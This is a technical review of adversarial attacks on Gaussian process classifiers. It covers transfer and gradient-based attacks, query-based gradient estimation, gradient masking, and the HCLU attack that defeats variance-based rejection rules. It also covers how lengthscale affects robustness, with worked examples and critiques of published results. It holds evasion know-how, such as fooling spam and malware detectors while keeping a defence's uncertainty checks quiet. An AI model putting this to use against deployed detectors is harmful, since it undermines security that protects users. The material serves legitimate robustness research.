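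Grosse and colleagues say Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack was the most effective against their Gaussian process classifiers, particularly when computed on the GPLVM copy. The digit results support this. On 1 against 9, examples computed on an ordinary network did not lower the GPC's accuracy, while examples from the copy lowered it to 56.6%. The copy imitates a GPLVM rather than the GPC, so a transfer attack can work even when the substitute only loosely imitates the target's type of model. The spam results don't fit the claim, because FGSM with ε = 0.1 and JSMA, both computed on an ordinary network, reduced the GPC's accuracy to 7.0% and 5.8%, far lower than the L2 attack did.

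One possible explanation is that the RBF kernel measures Euclidean distance, which makes it most vulnerable to attacks that minimize the Euclidean length of the change. This fits the finding that Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack hardly affected the GPC on any task where it was tested. But an attack that stops as soon as it has fooled the substitute may produce a change too small to fool another model. On the GPLVM copy for 1 against 9, the L-infinity attack changed no pixel by more than 0.05 on average. The experiments don't separate the effect of the norm from that of the size of the change.

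The high accuracy in the malware column is probably weak evidence of robustness, because about 93% of the files are harmless and a classifier that called every file harmless would score 93%. FGSM with ε = 0.4, computed on the GPLVM copy, lowered the GPC's accuracy by only 4.4 points, to 94.8%. But if the test files had the same mix as the whole set and all the new errors were on malware, the GPC missed more than half of the malware.

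Some of the other results seem to come from faults in the attacks. On both digit tasks, every model fell to about 50% accuracy on examples computed on the linear support vector machine, even at ε = 0.001. Changing each pixel by a thousandth of its range can't plausibly flip half the decisions of six or seven different models. On spam, the same attack raised the GPC's accuracy from 92.7% to 100% as ε grew, as an attack with its sign reversed would.

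The GPFGS results have a similar oddity. On 1 against 9, five of the seven models tested on GPFGS examples scored exactly 51.0% at ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The most likely reason is that the attack pushed every digit towards the same class, so each model was right only about the digits that already belonged to that class. The average size of the GPC's latent mean also rose from 3.5 to 9.7, so the digits were moving well into a class's region. The rule as printed, without the factor c, would produce exactly this pattern. If the experiments used that rule, their results understate what GPFGS can do by about half.

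### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker who can only send inputs and read the outputs can still estimate a gradient. The direct way is to nudge one feature at a time, which takes two queries per feature, or 1,568 queries for a single gradient on an image of 784 pixels. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) nudges all the features together. It draws a vector Δ whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, queries the classifier at x + αΔ and x − αΔ for a small α, and computes

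ĝ = [L(x + αΔ) − L(x − αΔ)] / 2α · Δ

where L is the output that the attacker wants to change. One such estimate is very noisy, so the attacker averages over several random vectors.

The two-point classifier shows why the average is right. At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient of the latent mean is (2.07, −0.62). With Δ = (1, 1) the latent mean changes at a rate of 2.07 − 0.62 = 1.45, so the estimate is (1.45, 1.45). With Δ = (1, −1) the rate is 2.69 and the estimate is (2.69, −2.69). Neither estimate equals the true gradient, but their average does. The estimate for each feature includes noise from the slopes of all the other features, and this noise cancels only over many draws. To get most of the signs right on an image, the attacker needs roughly as many random vectors as there are pixels. PGD can make progress with fewer, because a rough direction is often enough.

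For a GPC, the probe αΔ has to be much shorter than the lengthscale, or the queries land where the slope is different. Its Euclidean length is α√d, where d is the number of features, so with 784 pixels and a lengthscale of 0.5, α should be well under 0.018. The output also needs enough digits to show a difference between the two queries. If the service returns only the class, both queries almost always give the same answer and the estimate is zero.

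Rounding can hide just as much. For unmodified 3s and 8s, Grosse and colleagues report an average latent mean of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ in absolute value. (The table's caption calls this figure a variance, but the text calls it a mean.) A mean that small gives a class probability of 0.50000000 to eight decimal places, although the classifier was 94.4% accurate. A service that rounded probabilities to six places would return 0.5 for a typical digit, leaving SPSA no differences in output from which to estimate a gradient.

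### Gradients that vanish or mislead

Gradient masking occurs when a gradient attack fails on a classifier even though adversarial examples exist near the input, because the gradients vanish or point in the wrong direction. Both problems happen with an RBF kernel.

Gradients vanish partly because computers round extremely small numbers to zero. With a lengthscale of 0.5 and a signal variance of 1, the kernel value at distance d is e^(−2d²). Single-precision arithmetic, the usual format on graphics processors, cannot store a positive number below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

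| Distance to the training example | Exact kernel value | Value in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| 7 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴³ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴³, to about two digits |
| 7.5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 0 |

In single precision, the stored kernel value is exactly zero beyond a distance of about 7.2, or 6.6 on hardware that drops the very smallest numbers. Every term of the gradient is multiplied by a kernel value, so the gradient is exactly zero at any input beyond that distance from all training examples. Two black-and-white images are about 7.2 apart when they differ in just over 50 of their 784 pixels. In double precision the limit is about 19. For any lengthscale, the limit is about 14 lengthscales in single precision and 39 in double.

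Both attacks malfunction without an error message when the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so GPFGS returns the input unchanged. GPJM as printed sets features to zero one at a time, in the order the software lists them. If the tester counts these runs as unsuccessful attacks, the classifier looks robust.

The attacker can solve this part of the problem by replacing each kernel value with exp(−(dᵢ² − d_min²)/2ℓ²), where dᵢ is the distance to training example i and d_min is the distance to the nearest one. This multiplies all the kernel values by the same positive number, which changes neither the direction of the gradient nor the sign of the latent mean. The nearest example now has a value of 1, and nothing important underflows. The attacker must still check the result on the deployed classifier, because it may itself compute a latent mean of zero and fall back on a default class.

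Rescaling doesn't help when following the exact gradient leads away from the adversarial inputs. The two-point classifier assigns (2, 0) to class +1, and the gradient of the latent mean there is (−1.45, 0), so the latent mean falls as the input moves right, away from both training points. From this start, PGD with an L-infinity budget of 3 ends at (5, 0), where the latent mean is still positive at 0.0008. It misses the negative training point, which is within the budget and has a latent mean of −2.19. Every search that starts to the right of about x₁ = 1.2 fails in the same way, because the latent mean peaks there and falls off on both sides.

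The notebook *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, an example for a library of attacks, shows the same thing on a less artificial data set. It trains a GPC on 100 points that form two interlocking crescents, using the Laplace approximation and a lengthscale of 0.4, and runs PGD from ten new points. Many of the attempts fail because the gradients lead away from the boundary. Han and Rubinstein had earlier found this problem in support vector machines, whose decision function is also a weighted sum of RBF kernel values plus a constant. They trained two on the same two-feature data, with kernels equivalent to lengthscales of 0.07 and 0.007, and both classified the test data perfectly. From two starting points, gradient descent reached the boundary of the smoother model, but on the other model it moved away from the boundary or took far more steps. They explain that an input can become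 less similar to its own class without becoming more similar to the other.

Han and Rubinstein count an attack as successful only if gradient descent changes the decision within 30 steps. Their results therefore measure how hard the model is to attack with that particular search, and don't fully support their broader claim that a less smooth kernel improves security without reducing accuracy. For example, an attacker who knows where examples of the other class lie doesn't need the gradient to find them.

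For more than two classes, Han and Rubinstein propose following the gradient of the ratio of the current class's score to another class's score, since plain gradient descent can lower both scores without changing which is higher. For a GPC, the ratio would have to use class probabilities, because latent means can be zero or negative.

### Exposing a failed search

Comparing PGD with SPSA is a common test for gradient masking. PGD uses exact gradients and should do better, so if SPSA finds more adversarial examples, something is wrong with the gradients. Yadav and colleagues ran the comparison on several kernel machines. For a support vector machine with an RBF kernel on images of clothing, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, accuracy was 51% under PGD and 77% under SPSA. They found no sign of masking except in some models that approximate a kernel with random features. For an RBF kernel, however,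 passing the test proves little, because SPSA estimates the same gradient that PGD computes. The test can't detect a correct gradient that leads away from the boundary, as at (2, 0) on the two-point classifier, where both attacks would move right and fail.

A search without gradients can find an adversarial example. The tester takes the nearest training example that the GPC assigns to the other class, draws a straight line to it from the input, and bisects the line repeatedly to find where the decision changes. From (2, 0), this finds the boundary at the origin. From (0.5, 0.5), it finds an adversarial example just beyond (0, 0.33), at a distance of 0.53; the minimum is 0.5. The search takes a few dozen predictions, and a gradient attack that finds only a more distant adversarial example, or none, has failed on that input. If some features can't vary continuously, the tester can switch them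 one by one to the training example's values.

Transfer attacks provide a similar comparison. Given the same budget, an attack that uses the GPC's own gradients should beat one computed on a different model. On spam data in the 2017 study, GPJM, the direct attack, changed an average of 6.85 features when it succeeded and left the GPC with 39.0% accuracy. JSMA computed on an ordinary network changed an average of 3.79 features to fool that network and left the GPC with 5.8% accuracy. GPJM was clearly not the best attack available, so its results overstate the GPC's robustness.

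Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows, because a larger region contains the smaller one. Single-step attacks break this rule by overshooting. In separate measurements on 3 against 8, GPFGS left the GPC with 92.6% accuracy at ε = 0.1 and 94.4% at ε = 0.2. The tester should keep the attack's best result over all smaller steps. With pixels between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, which the GPC assigns to one class. A good attack must therefore bring accuracy down to that class's share of the test set or lower. A budget of 1 lets the attacker turn any image into any other, so accuracy should reach zero.

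It also helps to log each search. Comparing a few gradient entries with finite differences can reveal a wrong formula, and the sign of the first change in the latent mean shows whether the search is moving in the wrong direction. A gradient of exactly zero suggests underflow. If the latent mean keeps shrinking towards zero without changing sign while the distance to the nearest training example grows, the search is moving away from the training data, and the tester should restart it from a point closer to the other class.

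## Keeping the classifier confident while changing its decision

An attacker who takes a GPC's latent variance into account can usually find an input that the GPC misclassifies confidently, with a latent variance no higher than the original input's. This requires a larger change to the input than an attack that ignores the variance. In 2017, the GPC's uncertainty looked like a promising defence because, if adversarial inputs lie further from the training data than ordinary ones, their latent variance is higher and the operator can refuse them. Experiments partly support this for attackers who ignore the latent variance.

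### Refusing inputs with unusual latent values

Grosse and colleagues tested the defence on their four two-class tasks. They refused an input when its latent mean or latent variance fell outside a 95% interval of the values for unmodified inputs. The following table gives the percentage of inputs they refused.

| Inputs | 3 against 8 | 1 against 9 | Malware | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.4 | 8.9 | 11.0 | 8.1 |
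| GPJM on the GPC | 0.0 | 29.8 | 0.0 | 96.6 |
| GPFGS on the GPC, ε = 0.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| GPFGS on the GPC, ε = 0.4 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| FGSM on an ordinary network, ε = 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| FGSM on an ordinary network, ε = 0.4 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| JSMA on an ordinary network | 0.0 | 31.3 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 on an ordinary network | 0.0 | 0.2 | – | 0.0 |

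On spam, the rules refused nearly all the examples from GPJM and JSMA and all those from FGSM at ε = 0.4, but none from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. They also missed 94% of the FGSM examples at ε = 0.1. This matters more because that attack cut the GPC's accuracy to 7.0%, compared with 5.6% at ε = 0.4, so an attacker loses almost nothing by taking the smaller step.

On 1 against 9, the rules refused every FGSM example at ε = 0.4 but fewer than a tenth of them at ε = 0.1. On 3 against 8, they refused at most 4.8% of the examples from any attack. On malware, no attack led to more refusals than the unmodified files did.

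The rule for the latent mean explains part of the failure on malware. The two classes have latent means of opposite sign, so an interval that covers both also contains zero. An attack that moves a file far from all the training examples brings its latent mean close to zero, so the rule accepts the file. GPFGS at ε = 0.4 reduced the average size of the latent mean on malware from 0.31 to about 10⁻⁴¹.

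The latent variance should have risen in these cases, because with an RBF kernel it approaches the signal variance far from the data. But the variances that Grosse and colleagues list for malware fall from 0.055 to about 10⁻¹⁶¹ as the step grows, so they can't be the latent variance of a GPC with an RBF kernel. If the rule used them, the zeros in the malware and 3-against-8 columns provide little evidence of whether latent variance can reveal an attack.

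In a second test, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, trained new GPCs on the same tasks and found that latent variance generally rose with the size of the change to the input. JSMA raised it about fivefold on the spam task. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack lowered it on every task where they ran that attack, although the attack isn't designed to affect variance. Grosse and colleagues suspect the variance fell because the attack and the RBF kernel both use Euclidean distance.

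They then sorted the latent means and variances of held-out inputs, set the thresholds at the fourth lowest and fourth highest values, and refused any input that fell outside them. An attacked input counted as correct if the GPC refused it or gave it its original class, and accuracy by this measure was generally above 90%. This slightly overstates how well the rule works, because it also counts attacks that would have failed anyway. On spam, however, accuracy was only about 36% for FGSM with medium-sized steps and for GPFGS at ε = 0.1. The L2 attack on 1 against 9 was again among the exceptions.

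The attackers in both tests did not know about the rule, so any change in the latent variance was a side effect of changing the decision. The high refusal rates on spam don't show that every adversarial example changes the variance. Grosse withdrew the 2017 paper in January 2019, commenting that a modified attack can break the thresholds.

### The HCLU attack

The modified attack looks for a high-confidence, low-uncertainty (HCLU) adversarial example. Grosse and colleagues write it as a constrained optimization over the change δ:

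minimize ‖δ‖₂

subject to p(other class at x + δ) > 0.95

and v(x + δ) ≤ v(x)

The attack minimizes the Euclidean length of the change to the input under two constraints. The classifier must give the wrong class a probability above 95%, and the latent variance must be no higher than the original input's. If the original passes a rule that rejects inputs with high variance, the adversarial example does too, so the attacker doesn't need to know the threshold.

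The confidence constraint above corrects the one printed in the paper, which requires only that the larger of the two class outputs exceed 0.95. An input that the GPC already classifies confidently and correctly would satisfy the printed constraint unchanged. The paper also uses "confidence" for the latent mean. A latent mean of 0.95 would give a class probability of at most 0.72, so anyone repeating the experiment should state which quantity they constrain.

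Grosse and colleagues solved the problem with SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. Since both constraints are nonlinear in δ, sequential quadratic programming is a natural choice of solver. At each step it approximates the objective by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones, then solves the simpler problem to find the next step. This takes the gradient of the latent mean, which the earlier attacks also use, and the gradient of the latent variance. For the RBF kernel the latter is

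∇v(x) = −(2/ℓ²) Σᵢ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (xᵢ − x), where c = (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹ k*

The gradient of the variance has the same form as the gradient of the mean, but its weights cᵢ change with the input and don't depend directly on the labels. Where the cᵢ are positive, moving toward a training example of either class lowers the variance.

For data where the attacker wants to change few features, the same paper adds an optional second step to GPJM. After each change that pushes the latent mean toward the other class, the attack changes more features until the latent variance falls below a chosen limit. The attack succeeds when the GPC misclassifies the input with the required confidence, and fails if it changes too many features first.

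### A second attack on the two-point classifier

The attacks on the two-point classifier start at (0.5, 0.5), where the probability of class +1 is 0.62 and the latent variance is 13.7. The GPFGS attack with ε = 0.6 ended at (−0.1, 1.1), where the kernel values are 7.46 and 9.10. They add up to 16.56 and differ by 1.65, so the variance is

25 − 16.56²/(2 × 39.39) − 1.65²/(2 × 32.62) ≈ 21.5

A rule that rejects inputs with variance above 18, for example, would catch this attack. The variance rose mainly because GPFGS increased the second feature. At the starting point the gradient of the variance is about (−7.0, 11.3), so increasing the second feature raises the variance faster than decreasing the first. PGD brought the second feature back down and ended at (−0.1, 0.1), where the variance is 13.3, slightly lower than at the start. The same rule would therefore miss PGD, even though PGD doesn't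 use the variance.

Neither attack produces a confident mistake. An attacker can match the classifier's original confidence by using the symmetry of the problem and moving the input by 1.0 to the mirror point (−0.5, 0.5). The latent mean there is −1.24 and the variance is again 13.7, so the GPC is exactly as confident in class −1 as it was in class +1, and neither latent value is unusual.

The nearest solution is slightly closer than the mirror point. Suppose the attacker requires a probability of at least 0.62 for class −1 and a variance of at most 13.7. Lowering the second feature raises the confidence, so the first feature doesn't have to move as far. A numerical search places the nearest point that meets both constraints at about (−0.43, 0.29), a distance of 0.95.

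| Point | Distance from the start | Latent mean | Latent variance | Probability of class −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the start | 0 | 1.24 | 13.7 | 0.38 |
| (−0.1, 1.1), GPFGS | 0.85 | −0.17 | 21.5 | 0.51 |
| (−0.1, 0.1), PGD | 0.72 | −0.30 | 13.3 | 0.53 |
| (−0.43, 0.29), nearest with both constraints | 0.95 | −1.19 | 12.2 | 0.62 |
| (−0.5, 0.5), the mirror point | 1.00 | −1.24 | 13.7 | 0.62 |

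At the nearest point the variance is 12.2, well below the limit, so the attacker would have to move just as far without the variance constraint. This is because the GPC is confident only near its training data, where the variance is low anyway. The constraint matters, however, to an attacker who only wants to change the decision. The nearest point on the decision boundary is (0, 0.5), which is 0.5 away, but the variance there is 15.9. To cross the boundary without raising the variance, the attacker has to go to about (0, 0.17), which is 0.60 away.

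The confidence constraint can also be impossible to meet. The averaged probability in this classifier never exceeds about 0.75, so an HCLU attack that requires 0.95 fails from every starting point. That failure would reflect the classifier's generally low confidence, not robustness. Before running the attack, a tester should check how confident the GPC is on ordinary inputs of the other class and set the threshold within that range.

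### How large the changes were

Grosse and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on every input for spam, malware and 1 against 9, and on 93% of inputs for 3 against 8. These rates are less impressive than they look because the attack minimizes the perturbation without limiting its size. A solution exists if the GPC classifies at least one training example of the other class confidently and with low enough variance, since the attacker can turn the input into a copy of that example. The failures on 3 against 8 may well be cases where the solver missed a solution that exists.

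The size of the change is therefore more informative than the success rate, but the reported sizes are hard to interpret. Grosse and colleagues describe them as L2 lengths, with averages of 0.64 for spam, 23.4 for 3 against 8, 39.5 for malware and 47.4 for 1 against 9. If pixels run from 0 to 1, two images of 784 pixels can be at most 28 apart in Euclidean distance, so 47.4 cannot be an L2 length. The paper's formula for L2 adds up the absolute changes to all features. If the averages were computed that way, 47.4 is an average change of 0.06 per pixel, and the Euclidean length is between 1.7 and 6.9.

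On malware, a total change of 39.5 is equivalent to switching about 40 of the 1,223 features. In 2017, GPJM needed to switch about two just to change the decision, though on a different GPC. Confident misclassification may therefore take many more edits to a file, and each edit could break it. The optimization also treats features as continuous. Most of the malware features are binary, so the result may not correspond to any possible file unless the attacker rounds it and tests it again.

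Dropping the variance constraint hardly changed the perturbation sizes, except on the 3 against 8 task, but it often let the variance rise. Avoiding a rule based on variance therefore required little extra change to the input on most tasks, as with the confident attack on the two-point classifier.

Grosse and colleagues also argue that HCLU examples still look like the original digit, not the one the GPC predicts. They show four examples, each the least changed of those made from its class. These show that convincing HCLU examples exist, but a typical one may look worse. A fair test would be to ask people to name the digits in a random selection.

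### Whether the misplaced confidence transfers

Grosse and colleagues then tested other classifiers on the HCLU examples, all of which they had computed on the GPC. One was a Bayesian neural network. This kind of network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, and it estimates its uncertainty by sampling several sets of weights.

On 1 against 9 and on malware, most of the other models classified only about 1% of the examples correctly, and the Bayesian network about 5%. On 3 against 8, most models classified around 20% correctly. On spam, the Bayesian and ordinary networks classified about 10% correctly, and a linear support vector machine about 50%. The exception was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which on spam and malware did as well as a model that always guesses the more common class.

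About 96% of the files in the malware dataset are harmless. If the attacked files had the same mix, a model could only fall to 1% accuracy by labelling nearly all the altered harmless files as malware. That would be useful for blocking someone else's files, but a malware author wants malware to be labelled as harmless.

The Bayesian network was also confident in many of its wrong predictions on HCLU examples and uncertain about some of its correct ones. An attacker could thus use a GPC as a substitute model to defeat the uncertainty estimate of a different kind of Bayesian model without access to that model.

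For comparison, Grosse and colleagues made high-confidence examples on an ordinary network with Carlini and Wagner's attacks. The attacks' κ setting controls how far the wrong class's score must exceed the right one's, and they used κ = 20, the value Carlini and Wagner recommend for transfer to other models. The Bayesian network treated these examples much like ordinary data and had low confidence in those it misclassified. Grosse and colleagues also tried values of κ up to 80 against the GPC. Neither its accuracy nor the size of its latent mean changed consistently with κ, and the latent means stayed close to those of ordinary inputs that the GPC misclassifies.

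Grosse and colleagues distinguish Bayesian from non-Bayesian confidence and conclude that attacks do not transfer equally well in both directions. HCLU examples fooled both ordinary and Bayesian models, whereas high-confidence examples from an ordinary network did not produce confident mistakes in the GPC or the Bayesian network. A difference between the two kinds of confidence could explain this, but so could the size of the change. HCLU must move an input well into the other class's region, and any reasonable classifier may confidently misclassify an input moved that far. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to give both attacks the same Euclidean budget and compare how confidently the models misclassify the successful examples.

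### Running the attack with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module, a collection of attacks with a common interface, contains the HCLU attack under the name HighConfidenceLowUncertainty. The example notebook *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy* runs it on the GPC trained on two interlocking crescents. The attack has four settings:

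- conf is the class probability that the wrong class must reach.
- unc_increase is a limit on the latent variance, as a multiple of the original input's variance.
- min_val and max_val are the lowest and highest values that any feature may take.

The notebook's first run sets conf to 0.75 and leaves unc_increase at its default. The second sets unc_increase to 0.9, so the variance must fall by at least 10%. The notebook presents this as an additional step, but a tester who skips it runs a high-confidence attack with no meaningful limit on uncertainty. Setting unc_increase to 1 reproduces the constraint in the 2018 paper.

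The two runs differ in their allowed feature range as well as in their variance limit. The first allows features between −1 and 2 and the second only between 0 and 2, although parts of the crescents have negative coordinates. Either or both could affect the pictures.

In the first run, some inputs follow the gradient away from all the data, as they do under PGD. A variance limit rules out these endpoints because their variance is too high, but it doesn't give the solver another point to move toward.

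The straight-line search between the input and a training example of the other class can give the solver a better starting point. The tester begins at an example that already meets both constraints and moves toward the input, stopping just before either constraint fails. On the two-point classifier, with the constraints used above, the search from (−1, 0) toward (0.5, 0.5) stops 0.96 from the input, and the optimum is 0.95 away. If the solver returns a more distant point, or none, the tester should restart it from where the search stopped.

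### Changing the whole predictive distribution

The HCLU attack puts limits on two numbers. Arce and colleagues take a more general approach. In their point attack, the attacker chooses a target value for one average over the model's predictions. Their distribution attack instead uses a target for the entire predictive distribution, and minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that target to the distribution the model predicts at the altered input.

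The gradient of that divergence is harder to estimate because it contains a ratio of two averages over the posterior, and replacing each with a sample average gives a biased result. For example, if a quantity is 1 or 3 with equal probability, its average is 2 and the reciprocal of that average is 0.5. Estimating the reciprocal from a single draw gives 1 or 1/3, which average to 0.67. Using more draws reduces the bias but never removes it.

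Arce and colleagues remove it with a multilevel Monte Carlo method:

1. Start with an estimate from a small number of posterior samples, and imagine a series of better estimates, each with twice as many samples as the last.
2. Write the exact gradient as the first estimate plus the expected corrections from each level to the next.
3. Pick a level at random, with high levels less likely than low ones, and compute only that level's correction.
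4. Divide the correction by the probability of picking its level, so that the average over many repetitions equals the whole sum.

The attacker then takes a step and projects the input back into the permitted region, as in PGD. If the probabilities of the levels fall fast enough, the expected number of samples per step is finite.

They tested both attacks on linear regression models of wine quality, the heating load of buildings and Californian house prices. The target for the point attack was a predicted mean of twice the average in the training data. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the typical distance from that target fell from 5.94 to 1.39 for wine, from 5.96 to 3.52 for heating and from 2.27 to 0.025 for house prices. The target for the distribution attack was double the mean and four times the variance. The divergence fell from 20.0 to 8.4 for wine, from 31.5 to 15.8 for heating and from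 4.0 to 0.9 for house prices.

On a Bayesian neural network that rates wines, a budget of 0.7 was enough to raise the predicted probability of a quality above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9. The distribution attack also worked well for most attackers with partial knowledge of this network, but not for one who knew only the seven least informative of the 11 features.

Changing only the uncertainty was harder. In a regression with only 10 training points, Arce and colleagues tried to quadruple the variance at one input without changing the mean. A budget of 1 was not enough, because the input lay among the training data and the attack had to move it outside them. With about 700 training points, most of the predictive variance was noise in the outcome, which no change to the input can affect. An attack could still raise the variance when the two features had a correlation of 0.98, because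 the data then barely vary in one direction.

Arce and colleagues did not test a GPC, or any model with an RBF kernel. Their linear regressions with known noise and a Gaussian prior on the coefficients are Gaussian processes with a linear kernel, but they predict numbers, not classes. The two earlier attacks on uncertainty that they discuss in most detail, from 2021 and 2024, come from neural network research. One alternates PGD steps on the mean and on the uncertainty, much like the extended GPJM. No attack on a GPC's uncertainty appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, so the 2018 HCLU experiments are still the most direct evidence.

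Applying the distribution attack to a GPC requires a choice of distribution. With two classes, the predictive distribution over labels is just the class probability, and matching it would not necessarily get an input past a rule that checks the variance. The attacker should instead target the Gaussian distribution of the latent value. For a target with mean μ_A and variance v_A, the divergence is

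½ [ln(v/v_A) + (v_A + (μ_A − μ)²)/v − 1]

where μ and v are the latent mean and variance at the altered input. This formula is exact, so the attack needs no sampling.

On the two-point classifier, suppose the target is a latent mean of −1.24 and a variance of 13.7. The divergence is 0.23 at the starting point, 0.07 where GPFGS ended and zero at the mirror point. This version of the attack has an advantage over HCLU against rules like those of Grosse and colleagues, which reject unusually low or high values. HCLU sets only an upper limit on the variance and a lower limit on the confidence, so it can produce an input that these rules reject because the classifier is too certain about it. An attacker who copies the typical latent mean and variance of the other class stays within the accepted range for both.

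## How the kernel and its lengthscale change the outcome

Shortening the lengthscale of a Gaussian process classifier (GPC) changes which attacks succeed but doesn't reliably make it harder to attack. In the most direct experiment, from 2021, classifiers with short lengthscales held up better against large one-step changes, while those with long lengthscales held up better against optimized L2 attacks. A much larger study from 2026 found huge differences between kernels and training methods, but it tested related models that have no latent variance.

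### Steepness and the region of confidence

Each training example adds its weight times a kernel value to the latent mean. With an RBF kernel, this contribution changes fastest at a distance of one lengthscale ℓ from the example, where its slope is 0.61·s²/ℓ times the weight. If the weight stays the same, halving the lengthscale doubles this slope. This is why Grosse, Smith and Backes describe a GPC with a short lengthscale as steep and one with a long lengthscale as flat.

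That description is accurate near the training data but can be wrong at the decision boundary. The table below shows the two-point classifier, with training points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), refitted at four lengthscales. The slope is the derivative of the latent mean with respect to the first feature at the origin, which lies on the boundary.

| Lengthscale | Slope at (0, 0) | Probability of class +1 at (1, 0) | At (2, 0) | At (4, 0) |
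|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.48 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The region where the classifier is confident grows with the lengthscale. At a lengthscale of 2, the GPC is slightly more confident at (2, 0) than at the nearest training point, and it still favours class +1 at (4, 0), three units from that point. However, the slope at the boundary first rises and then falls as the lengthscale gets shorter. At a lengthscale of 0.25, the latent mean has a slope of up to 5.6 close to each training point but is almost flat at the origin, which is four lengthscales from both.

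The boundary is the vertical axis at every lengthscale because of symmetry, so an attacker who starts at (0.5, 0.5) always needs a change of 0.5 to reach it. The distance to the boundary depends on how large the latent mean is compared with its slope, and the lengthscale affects both.

For any RBF kernel, changing the input by δ multiplies each kernel value by two factors:

k(x + δ, xᵢ) = k(x, xᵢ) · exp(δ·(xᵢ − x)/ℓ²) · exp(−‖δ‖²/2ℓ²)

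The last factor is the same for every training example, so it shrinks the latent mean but can't change its sign. Only the middle factor can change the decision, by giving more weight to the training examples that lie in the direction of δ. At very short lengthscales, the nearest training example outweighs all the others, and the GPC gives each input the class of its nearest neighbour. Shortening the lengthscale further then doesn't move the boundary.

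If no pixel hits the limit of its range, shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.4 multiplies every kernel value by 0.38 at a lengthscale of 8 and by about 6 × 10⁻²⁸ at a lengthscale of 1. Grosse, Smith and Backes used these two lengthscales for handwritten digits.

### Pairs of classifiers with similar accuracy

Comparing two lengthscales is fair only if both give a usable classifier. Grosse, Smith and Backes therefore trained GPCs with lengthscales up to 151 on each task and picked two lengthscales that gave similar accuracy. All the GPCs are binary classifiers that use an RBF kernel and the Laplace approximation. The following table shows the chosen lengthscales and the percentage accuracy on unmodified inputs when the GPC has to choose a class.

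| Task | Training examples | Short lengthscale | Accuracy | Long lengthscale | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 500 | 0.5 | 98.4 | 1.9 | 99.6 |
| Android malware | 750 | 0.5 | 94.0 | 1.9 | 94.8 |
| Spam | 500 | 0.3 | 91.7 | 5 | 90.2 |
| Forged banknotes | 500 | 0.3 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Handwritten 9 against 1 | 500 | 1 | 98.3 | 8 | 99.5 |
| Handwritten 3 against 8 | 500 | 1 | 93.4 | 8 | 97.1 |
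| House numbers, 9 against 1 | 1,500 | 8 | 88.5 | 16 | 87.6 |
| House numbers, 1 against 0 | 1,500 | 8 | 88.7 | 16 | 88.7 |

Grosse, Smith and Backes used transfer attacks, so that no attack depended on the lengthscale of the GPC under test. The attacks included FGSM with ε from 0.001 to 0.4, attacks that change one feature at a time, and Carlini and Wagner's attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity. They ran the attacks on every task except Android malware, and calculated the difference in accuracy between the two GPCs in each pair.

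The short lengthscale generally led to more of the attacked inputs being classified correctly, particularly under L-infinity attacks with ε above 0.01, but the long lengthscale did better against optimized attacks such as L2. They call the short lengthscale's overall advantage slight. They had expected the long lengthscale to do better, because a flat function needs a larger change in the input for the same change in output.

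The main figure for this result still has a labelling error in the final conference version. Values above zero mean that the short lengthscale did better according to the text, but that the long one did better according to the caption. The caption is probably wrong, because the introduction, results and conclusion all describe the finding consistently. But if Grosse, Smith and Backes misread the plot, the finding would be reversed, and only the underlying numbers or a new run could show which reading is correct.

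The split between attacks is plausible. FGSM shifts every feature by the same amount, in a direction chosen using a smooth substitute model. A GPC with a long lengthscale is also smooth and responds almost linearly to small changes, so many small shifts add up. A GPC with a short lengthscale bases its decision on a few nearby examples, so the attack has to move the input closer to a particular example of the other class. An optimized attack stops just past the substitute's boundary, where the two classes are nearly balanced. A decision based on a few examples may be easier to change there than one based on many. Grosse, Smith and Backes did not test these explanations.

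Their design also has weaknesses. The score is the accuracy under attack, not the accuracy lost, so on 3 against 8 it includes a 3.7-point lead that the long lengthscale has before any attack. The longer lengthscale is twice the shorter one for house numbers but almost 17 times as long for spam. Since all the attacks are transfer attacks, the results don't show how accurate either GPC would be against an attacker who uses that GPC's own gradient.

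### Refusing inputs at short and long lengthscales

Grosse, Smith and Backes also let each GPC reject inputs whose latent mean is zero. This made no difference for the long lengthscales. For the short ones it helped or had no effect, except in two cases on PDF malware. They suggest that a GPC with a long lengthscale classifies inputs confidently even in regions without training data, so it rarely rejects any. The common factor exp(−‖δ‖²/2ℓ²) supports this, because a large change brings the latent mean close to zero only when the lengthscale is short.

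With an RBF kernel, however, the latent mean far from the data is tiny but not exactly zero, so whether the rule applies depends on rounding. If the software tests whether the class probability equals 0.5 in double precision, it refuses inputs whose latent mean is smaller than about 10⁻¹⁶ in magnitude. If it tests whether the latent mean itself equals zero, it refuses far fewer. Anyone repeating the experiment should set an explicit threshold.

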